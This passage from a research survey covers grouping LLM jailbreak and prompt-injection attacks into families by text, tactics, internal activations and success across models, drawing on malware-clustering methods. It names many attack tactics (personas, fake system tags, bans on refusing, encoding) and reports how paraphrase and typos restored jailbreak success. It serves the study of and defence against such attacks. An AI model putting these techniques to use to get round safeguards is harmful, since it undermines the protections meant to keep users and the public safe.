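### Extracting tactics from chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) grouped descriptions of the tricks in each prompt instead of the prompts themselves. The researchers searched WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, for single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. They ran the prompts through a small model with light safety training and kept the 16,850 that drew a harmful answer.

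The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics, such as assigning the model a personality and hiding the request inside another task. For each prompt in the whole set, GPT-4 then restated the underlying request in plain words and listed the tactics, using the 35 definitions where they fitted and writing new ones where they did not. It also had to quote the passage in which each tactic appeared, which gives readers some means of checking its answers.

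This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, or just over six per prompt. Many described the same idea in different words, so the researchers computed an embedding of each tactic's definition and merged definitions whose similarity exceeded 0.75. They compared definitions rather than names because GPT-4 often gave the same tactic very different names. This left 5,688 clusters.

They applied the same process to 666 prompts from the Do Anything Now collection and got 510 clusters of tactics. Shen and colleagues had found 131 communities in about twice as many prompts. The two numbers measure different things, because a prompt belongs to one community but can contain many tactics. Tactics are better for describing composition, the use of several techniques in one attack, while communities are better for finding out who copied whom.

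The figure of 5,688 depends on the threshold and on how finely the researchers drew their first 35 definitions, so it is not a count of the ways to jailbreak a model. Their list treats hiding a request in a conversation, a play script, a JSON file and a CSV file as four tactics, but another analyst could reasonably count them as one. Some entries, such as asking politely or asking for a very long story, are hardly tricks. The researchers told GPT-4 to list every strategy that applied, which may have encouraged it to find tactics in ordinary phrasing.

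The 20 largest clusters make up only a small part of the total. The researchers take this as evidence of diversity, but a threshold that failed to merge equivalent definitions would produce the same pattern. Counted separately, the two collections had 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, which implies that only about 740 were common to both. People may use different tricks on different chatbots, or the process may have described the same tricks differently.

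### Clustering attack text since 2025

More recent studies rely mainly on embeddings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) computed them for successful attacks from a large public contest and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The map showed clusters for particular prohibited behaviours, with smaller clusters inside them for the attackers' strategies. One strategy was to supply a replacement for the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Another was to insert text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Strategies formed clusters only within a behaviour, as one would expect if the payload stays in the text. A two-dimensional map can also show gaps that do not exist in the original embeddings, so it is more useful for choosing which attacks to read than for classifying them.

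*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) clusters requests and tactics separately to avoid mixing topic with technique. The attacks came from an automated system targeting Llama-3-70B. The researchers used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms groups where samples are densely packed and can leave isolated ones out as noise, with a minimum group size of 15. They found 14 topics among the successful requests and nine families of tactics, including fictional framing, role-play and obfuscation.

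A more aggressive version of the attacking system produced more successful attacks, and the same clustering settings then gave 24 topics instead of 14, each more specific. The number of groups therefore depends partly on how many attacks an analyst has collected. The researchers say the nine tactic families resemble those in *WildTeaming at Scale*, but that paper counted 5,688. Most of that difference probably comes from how finely the tactics were divided, although the automated system may also have used a narrower range of tricks than human chatbot users.

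The study by Damianakis and Psounis is more informative because they had labels to compare the clusters with. They ran k-means on the embeddings of their payload-free templates from outside LLMail-Inject, with *K* = 33, the number of techniques in their labels. On the same scale from chance to perfect agreement, one encoder scored 0.137 without their instruction to represent strategy rather than topic, and 0.387 with it. A different encoder without the instruction scored 0.055.

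The instruction helped most within a single benchmark. Two templates from the same benchmark landed in the same cluster 98% of the time if they used exactly the same techniques and 39% of the time if they did not. Three clusters from the agent benchmark ASB contained the same 400 tool names and differed only in the techniques wrapped around them, so the leftover traces of the request had little effect on the encoder's output. Between benchmarks, though, differences in house style still affected the clustering more than differences in technique.

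The choice of algorithm also affected the results far more here than it had for Shen and colleagues. On the same templates, HDBSCAN formed between two and 16 clusters depending on the encoder, and with one encoder it discarded 81% of the templates as noise. If the groups were clearly separated, different algorithms should find roughly the same ones. There seem to be no clear boundaries between these templates, at least in the embeddings that Damianakis and Psounis tried.

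### Does rewording defeat the method?

A serious objection to grouping attacks by their text is that a language model can reword any template in seconds. An attacker who wants to avoid a text-based group can ask for a hundred versions, each different enough from the original to fall outside it. Attackers can also apply tactics to new requests in bulk. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 912 strategies from the dataset that accompanied *WildTeaming at Scale* with 125 requests and got 114,000 prompts.

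Shen and colleagues tested how well rewording works, though on models from 2023. The average success rate of prompts from the 11 large communities fell from 67.1% on the June version of GPT-3.5 to 10.3% on the version OpenAI released that November. The November version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside many of these prompts. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the user asked.

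The researchers altered the prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, asking ChatGPT for a paraphrase, or adding random typing errors. ChatGPT refused to paraphrase in fewer than 1% of cases. The most effective prompt originally succeeded 47.7% of the time. Translation raised this to 60.0%, the better of two ways of asking ChatGPT for a paraphrase raised it to 71.4%, and typing errors in 10% of the words raised it to 85.7%.

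Rewording restored the average success rate across all the prompts to only between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, compared with 67.1% before the update. It took between seven and ten attempts on average to do better than the original prompt, which is still very few for an attacker who can automate them. Many paraphrases evidently lost whatever had made the jailbreak work, so a collection of successful attacks should contain fewer rewordings than a model could produce.

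Simple text measures would also have matched some of these versions to the original. If one word in ten has an error, a three-word sequence stays intact with probability 0.9³, or 0.73, and *J* is about 0.57. Edit distance would rate the two texts as even more similar. The typing errors that got the best prompt past GPT-3.5 would therefore have left it in the same group as the original, but a full paraphrase would probably not have been grouped with it.

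The usual way to handle paraphrases is to extract the tactics first and then group the attacks by tactic. Templates A and C both ask the model to answer as an old ship's cook would if he were writing to a friend, so a person or model summarizing the idea behind each will write nearly the same description.

Damianakis and Psounis provide the best evidence for this reply. They gave a language model definitions of 34 techniques and had it label thousands of templates and cite the words it based each label on. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its labels scored 0.92 when compared with those of a human who had not seen the model's labels, and 0.97 when compared with its own from a second run. The model could recognise the same techniques in templates from different benchmarks, even though clustering by embeddings had almost always separated those templates.

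These results support the reply but are not conclusive. One person, the study's first author, assigned the human labels, and the templates differed in wording because different people wrote them, not because anyone had reworded them to avoid recognition. A more direct test would have a model paraphrase each template and compare the labels before and after, counting only paraphrases that still work as attacks. The labelling model also has to read text written to manipulate models, so an attacker could try to influence the label.

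Extraction can still require clustering. If the labelling model can invent new tactics, as GPT-4 could for *WildTeaming at Scale*, its descriptions vary in wording, so an analyst has to cluster them and choose another threshold. A fixed list, such as the one Damianakis and Psounis used, avoids this, but a new technique then has to go under the nearest existing label or none. Some labels are also too common to help separate attacks. Direct manipulation of the model's instructions appeared in 99% of Damianakis and Psounis's templates from outside LLMail-Inject.

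Text similarity is still useful as a first pass because it is fast and can sort thousands of near copies into a few groups. The model then needs to label only a few members of each group. Damianakis and Psounis labelled only 4,000 of the LLMail-Inject templates, and they would have covered more distinct attacks with the same effort if they had removed near copies first. An analyst should keep the text groups after adding the tactic labels, since shared wording is often the only evidence that two attacks have a common source.

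## Grouping attacks by their effect on the model

Malware authors can rewrite a program until it looks nothing like the rest of its family, but it usually still has to do the same things when it runs. Analysts therefore also run each file, record what it does and group files that behave alike. Researchers can group jailbreaks in a similar way by giving each attack to a model and recording its effect, either on the model's internal calculations or on whether the model answers.

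### Running malware in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a simulated one, on which malware can run without doing damage. It logs the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or send data over a network. Packing hides much less from a sandbox than from a fuzzy hash, because the restored code makes the same calls as before.

Bayer, Milani Comparetti and colleagues (2009) explain in *Scalable, Behavior-Based Malware Clustering* that raw logs are hard to compare because programs can get the same result through different calls. One program may read 256 bytes from a file in a single call, while another reads them one at a time in 256 calls. Bayer and colleagues reduced each log to a profile, a set of entries that each pair a resource (such as a file or a network connection) with something the program did to it. The profile ignores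 the order of these actions and how often the program repeated them. If a program made up a random file name, the system traced the name back to the random number generator and replaced it with a placeholder, so that the name would not make two runs of the same program look different.

They then computed the Jaccard similarity of the profiles and linked samples that scored above 0.7. To save time, they used a kind of hashing that tends to give similar profiles the same hash, and compared only profiles whose hashes matched. For 75,692 samples, this cut comparisons from 2.9 billion to 67 million, and the whole job took two hours and 18 minutes.

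Bayer and colleagues tested the groups on 2,658 samples that a majority of six antivirus programs had assigned to the same family. Precision, the share of samples that belong to the most common family in their group, was 0.984. Recall, the share of samples in the group that holds the largest part of their family, was 0.930. Grouping by raw system calls did much worse, with a precision of 0.874 and a recall of 0.750 at the best threshold. The test was fairly easy, because it left out samples that the antivirus programs disagreed about, and four groups contained 86% of the remaining samples.

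The two largest groups were variants of Allaple, a polymorphic worm, with 1,289 and 717 samples. Antivirus programs had mixed up the variants' names. The profiles showed that only one variant copied itself to a particular system file, and that the other was much quicker to attack the machines it found.

Some groups were mistakes. One contained 25 samples from ten families that had nothing in common except that they crashed. Each crash started the same Windows error-reporting program, and the sandbox recorded this as the malware's behaviour. Another group held 179 programs for DOS, an older operating system. The sandbox could run them only through one Windows component, so they all looked alike.

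### The behaviours that define a group

Some malware families behave much more consistently than others. For *Virtual Machine Introspection Based Malware Behavior Profiling and Family Grouping*, Hsiao, Sun and Chen (2017) ran ten samples from each of four families in a virtual machine for five minutes each and recorded their calls to 43 Windows functions. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) between two members of the same family was 0.15 for Korgo and 0.52 for Sality. If an analyst linked only samples less than 0.3 apart, Korgo would mostly stay in one group, while Sality would probably split into several. The average distance between Sality and Internet Explorer was still much larger, at 0.93.

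The details of each call mattered. When Hsiao and colleagues kept only the function names and dropped the file names, settings and results, the average distance between Korgo and Internet Explorer fell from 0.87 to 0.36. Ordinary programs use many of the same functions as malware, but for other purposes.

The researchers arranged samples in a tree by repeatedly joining the two closest groups. For each group *G*, they listed *C(G)*, the calls that all or nearly all of its members made. Some of these are also common to the larger group one step up the tree, the parent *P*, so they removed them:

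*D(G) = C(G) − C(P)*

*D(G)* contains the behaviours that the members of *G* share but the parent group as a whole does not. This set serves as the group's signature, so an analyst can assign a new sample to the group whose signature it matches best.

Morstar, a family of unwanted software that comes bundled with installers, shows how the rule works. One group of 14 Morstar processes had 610 calls in common. The parent group shared 120 of these, which left 490 for the signature, including changes to Internet Explorer's settings. Another group's two members shared only the parent's 120 calls, so its signature was empty. Both had apparently failed to complete their attack during the recording. An empty signature is a useful warning that a group may consist of failed runs. The 25 crashing samples in the other study would not have had an empty signature, though, because they shared the activity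 of the error-reporting program.

### Measuring the effect inside a model

If a model's weights are public, an analyst can record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token as the model processes a prompt. Activations are the closest equivalent to a log of system calls, but they reflect the payload as well as the exploit. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a detector that works from a model's internal representations. It gave nearly identical scores to plain harmful requests and to requests in five kinds of wrapper, including DAN and role-play, because the words of the request contributed more to the score than those of the wrapper. A score like this is useful for detecting harmful prompts, but it can't sort them into families.

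Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, removed the payload by subtracting the activations on the plain request from those on the jailbroken one:

*Δa = a(jailbreak) − a(plain request)*

They took the activations from a middle layer, at the end of the user's instruction. The study covered 352 harmful requests and 25 types of attack on four open models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, where B stands for billions of parameters. For the comparison, they kept only the types that worked reasonably often on each model.

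Plotted in two dimensions, the differences clustered by type of attack. In the two Vicuna models, some related types also lay close together:

- an attack that forbids the usual words of refusal and one that restricts the writing style
- a role-play as an amoral chatbot and an attack that dictates a villainous opening for the answer
- an attack that places the request among poems and one that places it among unrelated writing tasks

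These pairings were less clear in Qwen 14B and MPT 7B.

Most of the types use a fixed template, so their samples share most of their words, and edit distance would have grouped them too. This makes the clustering by type less impressive. The exception was GCG, an algorithm that generates optimised strings. It produced a different string for each request, yet the effects of these strings clustered. This is the study's best evidence that activations can reveal a relationship that the wording does not, but the strings may have clustered only because they were all gibberish.

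Ball and colleagues warn that attacks with similar meanings do not necessarily work by a similar process. Their clusters looked much like the ones a person would make by reading the prompts, so the clusters may reflect how the model represents the text more than how the attacks defeat its safeguards. Attacks that read quite differently could also work the same way.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

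To test this, the researchers averaged the differences for each attack type into one list of numbers, called a jailbreak vector. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activations while it answered successful jailbreaks of every type. If two attacks work through different mechanisms, subtracting the vector for one should have little effect on the other.

Subtracting nearly any of the vectors stopped nearly every attack. The test used only jailbreaks that had already succeeded, and subtracting any one of the vectors cut their average success rate to 14% or less. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it between 57% and 71%. A 2026 version of the study found a similar contrast in three Llama models with stronger safety training, though only two or three types of attack worked on them often enough to test.

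Ball and colleagues conclude that diverse jailbreaks may share an underlying mechanism, but their result may instead reflect a shared effect. Every successful jailbreak moves a model from refusing towards answering, so every vector probably contains some of that movement. Subtracting it could restore the refusal even if the jailbreaks work through different mechanisms.

To look for the mechanism, the researchers also computed a harmfulness direction, the average difference in activations between harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. Successful jailbreaks usually reduced the activations' alignment with this direction. On most models, removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors made subtracting them much less effective at preventing jailbreaks. On Vicuna 13B, the average jailbreak success rate after subtraction rose from 2% to 48%. On MPT 7B, it rose only from 5%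 to 7%, so something else must account for most of the effect there. The size of the reduction in alignment also did not predict which attacks worked best. A role-play as an evil confidant succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen 14B, though it reduced alignment relatively little.

If all jailbreak vectors share a large component, an analyst could adapt the *D(G)* rule to sort them by subtracting their average and clustering what remains, just as Hsiao and colleagues removed the calls common to the parent group. The differences between families should then be clearer. Removing only the harmfulness direction did little to separate the vectors, which still had much else in common.

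### Evidence for separate mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open models. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations on a prompt whether the jailbreak will succeed. Half of the training examples were successful jailbreaks, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

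When the test set contained the same attack methods as the training set, the probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy on the unseen method was typically below 70% and often below 50%. The probes transferred consistently well only on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues infer that different methods exploit different features of a model, but add that universal features may still exist in a form their probes could not detect.

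An accuracy below 50% means the probe's signal pointed the wrong way. This may be because the probes partly learned to recognise the attack methods. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do well on familiar ones by identifying the method and predicting its usual result. That would not help with a new method, however that method worked. Balancing successes and failures within each method would show how much of the accuracy came from this shortcut.

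The two studies also differed in what they compared. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared jailbreaks that worked with jailbreaks that failed. Most attacks may push a model in roughly the same direction, with details specific to each method determining whether the push is enough. Attacks would then form one broad family with many subfamilies, and an analyst could find either the family or the subfamilies depending on which prompts they compared.

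A single harmfulness direction may combine two signals. The more recent *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it along different directions. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of harmfulness. The paper's clustering of activations showed that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

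Attacks can be divided by mechanism according to which of the two signals they reduce, harmfulness or refusal. Some of the drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues observed may have been a drop in refusal. They measured at the end of the instruction, a position that other researchers had linked to refusal. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, the drop was smaller on every model except MPT 7B.

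*HARC* (2026) found the same separation of harmfulness and refusal in five families of models, but only in certain layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverged most in the late layers. The choice of layer also affects which prompts appear related. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plotted activations from three layers of Llama 2 7B. Successful jailbreaks resembled harmless requests at layer 5 but lay among the harmful ones by layer 15. An analyst who clustered activations from only one layer could therefore misjudge what the attack does.

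Subtracting the plain request may not remove every trace of its topic either. According to the researchers' summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions can vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A jailbreak that suppresses the harmfulness signal might then leave one difference on requests about weapons and another on requests about fraud. Ball and colleagues used the same set of requests for every attack, which prevents this variation from being mistaken for a difference between attacks.

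### Recording which models an attack defeats

Outsiders cannot see a closed model's activations, but they can test whether an attack works on it. Active Monitoring, a method from Piet and colleagues, also relies on the model's behavior, testing a suspected exploit on known harmful requests. To group attacks, an analyst can try each one on several models and record where it succeeds. Attacks that exploit the same weakness should succeed on the same models.

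Unrelated attacks can match because there are few possible records. Five models with two outcomes each give only 2⁵ = 32 patterns, so among any 33 attacks at least two must match. If every outcome were a coin toss, two unrelated attacks would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching, and about 155 of the 4,950 pairs in a collection of 100 attacks would match by chance.

Real outcomes are even less varied than coin tosses. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* lists success rates for 26 attack types, 23 of which have usable results on all four of its original models and on Llama 2 13B. Counting a model as defeated if more than half of the attempts succeed gives only seven patterns:

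| Models defeated | Number of attack types |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| MPT 7B | 2 |
| MPT 7B, Vicuna 7B | 3 |
| MPT 7B, Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B | 1 |
| MPT 7B, Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen 14B | 6 |
| Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B | 1 |
| Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen 14B | 1 |

Of the 253 possible pairs, 55 match, whereas about eight would match if the outcomes were coin tosses. The six types that defeat every model except Llama 2 would be hard to call a family by any other standard, since they include two role-plays, a set of rules about writing style and a request hidden among unrelated tasks.

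In the first five rows of the table, which account for most of the matches, the models can be ordered from weakest to strongest, and each attack defeats every model up to some point in that order. If attacks differed only in strength, five models would produce only six patterns, from no models defeated to all five. Of the 23 types, 21 fit this scheme. The other two are the attack that forbids words of refusal and a pretend developer mode. They are better evidence of mechanism than the many matches are, because they work on both Vicuna models but not on MPT 7B, which is otherwise the easiest to defeat.

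The success patterns also don't match the internal clusters. Of the three pairs that lay close together in the Vicuna models, only the amoral chatbot and the villainous opening have the same pattern. Two other templates ask for an encyclopedia article and differ by a single word, yet one succeeded on 10% of requests to Vicuna 13B and the other on 67%. They plainly share an origin, and any measure of text similarity would group them, but an analyst who sorted by success would separate them.

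*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* provides evidence from a much larger set of models. One of its methods, the Rasch model from educational testing, gives each model one score for resistance and each prompt one score for difficulty. Given a new model's responses to five prompts, this method predicted the model's overall attack success rate with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding information about the content of the responses reduced the error to 10.8 points. General resistance therefore explains much of the variation between models. However, the study sorted its prompts by topic of harm, so it did not test whether individual models are especially weak against certain techniques.

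Related models tend to fall to the same attacks, so adding more models helps less than the number of possible patterns suggests (over a million for twenty models). Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 attack strategies with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models. They measured two models' similarity by whether the same harmless prompts lay close together in both models' activations. The more similar the models, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Testing several versions of Llama may therefore add little to testing one, and an analyst would learn more from a smaller panel of dissimilar models.

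The number of attempts also affects the pattern. Angell and colleagues collected ten responses to each prompt and used a judge model to score how helpful and harmful each one was. They defined an attack's strength as the average score and its success as the highest. The two can differ widely. An attack that works on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. An analyst who tried it ten times might record a success, while one who tried it once would probably record a failure. Recording the attack's success rate on each model avoids this problem and preserves differences that a yes-or-no record loses.

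### Behaviour depends on the attack and the model

Malware can also behave differently from one machine to another. Some programs check for signs of a sandbox and exit if they find any. Others wait for a certain date, a command from their operator or a visit to a banking website. Bayer and colleagues made their sandbox more convincing by letting programs download files and by providing a mail server that accepted messages without delivering them. The sandbox had no modem, which malware called dialers need for their main job, but the dialers' start-up actions were distinctive enough to group them correctly. Analysts can also force a program to run branches it did not take by itself, because the code for those branches is in the file.

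A jailbreak's text does nothing until a model processes it, and different models may process it differently. A better sandbox can reveal more of a malware sample's behaviour by exposing hidden branches in its code. A jailbreak has no such branches, so running it on a second model produces a new behaviour, which may or may not resemble the first. The same weights can also react differently under another system prompt, so *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* treats 100 system prompts for one small model as 100 separate systems.

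Activations from different models cannot be compared directly. The five models that Kirch and colleagues used have between 3,072 and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, and a given position in that list has no shared meaning across models. An analyst could instead find the attacks most similar to each attack in two models and measure how much the two sets overlap, as Angell and colleagues did with harmless prompts. If the same attacks are similar to each other in many unrelated models, their family does not depend on one model's peculiarities. The weaker pairings in Qwen 14B and MPT 7B suggest that some of the Vicuna groups would fail this test.

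Failed attacks cause the same difficulty as the crashing malware. Nine of the 23 attack types in the table are alike in that they defeated none of the five models. They include misspelled requests, requests in Italian and a string of meaningless characters. An analyst should leave such attacks ungrouped until they work on some model, much as Ball and colleagues built vectors only for attacks that succeeded often enough.

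Outsiders who want to study a closed model's activations have to use an open model as a stand-in. Ball et al. and Kirch et al. both worked with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and neither study shows that the groups carry over to the much larger systems behind commercial chatbots. A provider could run the same analysis on its own model, but would have to repeat it after each update.

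## Defining families and assigning attacks to them

Clustering groups similar attacks, but an analyst still has to name the groups and decide where to put a new attack that resembles two of them. Other people can reach the same decision only if the analyst defines each group in writing. Antivirus researchers agreed on a naming convention in 1991, but jailbreak researchers have produced dozens of taxonomies (sets of categories, usually arranged as a tree) and disagree about what a family is.

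### How malware gets its names

The 1991 convention came from the Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO), an informal group of researchers. They sorted viruses into families by similarity of structure and admitted that nobody could define a family formally. Their naming rules were stricter, and barred analysts from naming a family after a company, a brand or a living person, or inventing a new name for a family that already had one.

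Microsoft uses a version of this convention. A name such as Backdoor:Linux/Mirai.B has four fields, and each commits the analyst to a different kind of claim:

- The type, "Backdoor", describes the main thing the program does, in this case giving an outsider control of the machine. The field holds one value, so an analyst has to choose if the program does several things.
- The platform, "Linux", is a fact that anyone can check by examining the file.
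- The family, "Mirai", is a judgement that the sample belongs with others because of features they share, which may include the same authors.
- The variant, "B", means that Microsoft recorded this version after version A. It does not mean that B descends from A.

Separate fields let an analyst revise one claim and keep the others. As Emotet gained new functions, for example, analysts could update its type without changing its family name. Even with this convention, companies often use different family names for the same malware.

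Most jailbreak taxonomies use "family" for something closer to a malware type. "Role-play" describes what an attack does and covers many prompts with no common source, just as "ransomware" covers many unrelated programs. The DAN prompts are more like a malware family, because people copied and revised a known original. Malware names often include a platform, and the closest equivalent for a jailbreak is the model and version on which the analyst saw the attack succeed.

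### How MLCommons built its taxonomy

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, needed a taxonomy to decide which jailbreaks to include in a test. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they built the taxonomy.

The taxonomy covers attacks that a user can carry out in a single prompt to a finished model. It excludes multi-turn conversations, tampering with training, instructions planted in documents, and attacks on the surrounding software.

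They then chose the way the attacker manipulates the prompt as the governing characteristic, the one property on which every division in the tree must be based. This rules out dividing attacks by the harm they aim at, which MLCommons already records in a separate list of hazards. Any attack can be used for many hazards, so mixing the two would put the same trick in several places. They also chose a single tree over several independent dimensions so that every attack would have exactly one place.

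The classification covers reusable kinds of attack, not individual prompts. It draws on a search of four scholarly databases and public lists on GitHub for work from 2015 to 2025. Under a separate rule, it also includes attacks that get wide press coverage or spread quickly among practitioners, even if no paper has described them.

From existing knowledge they drafted a tree from the top down, with four families:

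- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse hides the request in a code, unusual characters or a rigid format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or take on a persona.
- Composition and ordering relies on how the parts of the prompt fit together, for example harmless context before a harmful request, or fragments for the model to join.

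Every branching point has one written criterion for telling its branches apart.

They revised the draft from the bottom up by placing each collected attack in the tree. They flagged any attack that fitted two places or none, and any that made a category too vague. They first tried sharpening the definitions, and split or merged categories only if that failed. After every change they placed the whole collection again. If an attack still does not fit, their procedure is to add a trial branch and look for other attacks that use the same trick. Their example is prompts that exploit the limit on how much text a model can take in.

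Work on the tree stopped when a full round changed nothing. By then no attack needed a new category, no two categories described the same mechanism, and every leaf (a category at the end of a branch) had a real example. Every attack also had to fit exactly one leaf, and the tree had to stay small enough for people to use.

The result has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) adopted it unchanged and tested at least one leaf from each category. Future versions can add leaves but should not reclassify old attacks, since a model's score might then change only because the categories did.

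Maple and colleagues want an attack's placement to depend only on what an analyst can observe in the prompt, but one of their divisions seems to break this rule. It separates plain perturbations, which an attacker edits by hand for one prompt, from transferable ones, which usually come from an automated search and are meant for reuse. An analyst often can't tell whether a person or a program chose a particular paraphrase, so two identical prompts could belong in different leaves of the taxonomy.

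The one-leaf rule causes a larger problem because it excludes the attacks that are hardest to classify. An analyst places a mixed attack by its dominant mechanism and leaves it out of the taxonomy if no mechanism clearly dominates. These exclusions make it much easier to satisfy the stopping rule, which requires each attack to fit one leaf. The tree's stability is therefore weak evidence that jailbreaks naturally divide into seventeen kinds.

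Maple and colleagues also scored eight earlier frameworks against six requirements and found that none met more than three. One requirement is the one-leaf rule, which some of those frameworks reject on purpose. The comparison shows that the older frameworks do not suit this benchmark, but it does not show that they are bad taxonomies.

### Seven families and a student contest

*Guarding the Guardrails* instead handles mixed attacks by letting annotators give a dialogue as many labels as it needs. The researchers merged categories from earlier taxonomies into seven families, then revised them after reading the 1,364 dialogues from their student contest.

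| Family | What the attacker does | Dialogues | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Escalates gradually, or plants false facts or examples of compliance | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or puts the request in a less threatening setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses argument, authority, emotion or pressure | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or buries the request in a complex task | 289 | 13.1% |
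| Goal conflict | Sets another instruction against the safety rules | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in a special mode without limits | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 139 | 9.4% |

"Data poisoning" usually means corrupting the data that a model learns from, but in this dataset it means corrupting the conversation. Matching category names to merge this dataset with one that uses the usual meaning would mix two unrelated attacks.

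Dialogues in which the student asked without using any technique succeeded 6.4% of the time. The highest rate, 23.5%, came from ready-made strings that others had found by automated search. The researchers counted these strings outside the seven families because they regard automation as a separate dimension.

The success rates are hard to compare because the rows overlap. Their counts add up to 2,296, or nearly two families for each dialogue that used any. When a student succeeded with a role-play that escalated over several turns, the success counted for both impersonation and data poisoning, whichever of them caused it. The students also had different tasks, and one, getting round an arbitrary restriction, had a success rate of 48%. A family that students happened to use on that task would look more effective than it was.

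The highest and lowest of the seven rates come from only 34 and 13 successes. The target was also a small model, which may have failed to read some of the disguised requests. Encoding could succeed much more often against a larger model that can decode them.

The researchers then tested whether the taxonomy helps a model recognise jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attack dialogues, and it recognised 60 (65.9%). With the taxonomy in its instructions it recognised 71 (78.0%), gaining 13 dialogues and losing two. Since every dialogue was an attack, the test could not measure false alarms, and a long list of techniques may just make a model more likely to label any dialogue a jailbreak.

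Naming the techniques was much harder. On average, GPT-5 found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. The task was demanding because GPT-5 had to identify the techniques likely to make the target comply in its next answer, not just list those present. Even so, a detector that misses about three-quarters of the labels could not sort a collection by itself.

### Sorting by how the text is built

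Damianakis and Psounis call their taxonomy of prompt injection PIAtlas. To derive its classes, they held the attacker's request fixed and considered what else in the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They found six parts, and each became a class:

- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source, for example by imitating the format of a system message.
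- Obfuscation makes the text harder to inspect while leaving it readable to the model.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply, such as urgency or a claim of authority.
- Scenario framing changes the situation through a persona, a game or a fictional world.
- Output coercion constrains the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal.

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a system that generates attacks from the taxonomy, used a snapshot with 132 sub-techniques.

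An annotator labels the shortest stretch of text that changes one of the six parts, so a whole attack can belong to several classes. The annotator works in a fixed order, first decoding any hidden text, then looking for spoofed structure, output constraints, scenarios and social pressure, and finally for instruction manipulation.

Many of the rules concern borderline attacks, which annotators would classify differently if they had only the definitions of the six classes. A claim of authority is structural spoofing if it takes the form of a fake system tag, but social engineering if the attacker makes it in an ordinary sentence. Giving the model a persona is scenario framing, while an attacker who claims a role is using social engineering. Arguing that the model should not refuse is also social engineering, but forbidding it to refuse is output coercion.

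Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes an approximation and concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense. They allow a new class only if it works through a part of the text that no existing class covers, is not a technique of an existing class, appears in at least three independent sources, and calls for a different kind of defence.

To check whether six classes were enough, they reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 other schemes. They matched 779 to at least one class and judged that the other 709 concerned something else, such as the attacker's goal or the way the text reaches the model. None required a seventh class. This is encouraging, but the same researchers did the matching, and they could set aside a category that fit poorly by judging that it concerned something else.

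PIAtlas excludes collections of pure jailbreaks, which have no application instructions to override, but several of its techniques, including personas and bans on refusing, came from jailbreak research. In one of its sources, Agent-SafetyBench, 20 of the 24 templates turned out to be jailbreaks, and PIAtlas's existing classes were enough to label them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the scheme could cover jailbreaks with little change.

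### Sorting by production, by flaw or by target

Some taxonomies classify prompts by how they were made instead of by what they contain. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 attack methods and proposes a taxonomy of them. According to *Guarding the Guardrails*, this taxonomy sorts attacks by how the attacker constructs them, and separates prompts that people design from those generated by optimisation. This distinction helps estimate the resources an attack needs, since a person can type a template for free, while an optimisation program may need thousands of queries. It is less useful for sorting a collection, because most collected prompts come without a record of how they were made.

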